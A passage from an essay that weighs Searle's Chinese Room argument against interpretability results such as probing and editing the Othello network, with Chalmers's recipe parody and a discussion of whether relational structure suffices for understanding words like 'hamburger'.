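In 1980, Searle considered a related suggestion, that understanding English differed from not understanding Chinese only in that it involved more symbol manipulation. He found this incredible but said he hadn't shown it to be false. He also allowed that a program might be part of the explanation of understanding. He called this "an empirical possibility" but said nobody had given any reason to believe it.

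Discoveries about the insides of models probably wouldn't have changed Searle's mind, because he would have seen the structure researchers find there as more syntax. Suppose he ran the Othello network by hand. He would receive a list of symbols, do a lot of arithmetic, and hand out another symbol. A researcher who photographed his notes could use a probe to work out where every disc was. If she secretly changed a few of his figures, his next symbol would be a legal move for a different board position. He wouldn't know about the board, the change or even the game.

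Searle also thought that symbols have meaning only if someone outside the system gives it to them, so he could say that the researcher's probe supplied the meaning. The editing experiment makes that harder to believe, since the altered figures change the move whether or not anyone interprets them. Several critics had already argued that a running computer is a physical process, not "syntax alone". Chalmers parodied Searle's reasoning by arguing that recipes are syntactic, syntax isn't sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe isn't sufficient for making a cake.

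Chalmers's parody works against anyone who thinks programs have no effects. Searle can accept that the figures have effects and still deny that they mean anything to the system. Even Kim agrees that a system can track something without understanding it, as a thermostat does with temperature.

Othello is also an unusually favourable example. The game consists of positions and legal moves, so a network that keeps track of both isn't missing much. People cook, smell and eat hamburgers, and a model could relate the word "hamburger" correctly to every other word without having done any of these. According to van Duijn and colleagues, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) argue that much of human thought also depends on relations between concepts, since nobody has seen a prime number or a quark. For words like these, a model's internal structure may come much closer to what a person has. It leaves out more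 for "hamburger", but so does the understanding of someone who has only read about hamburgers.
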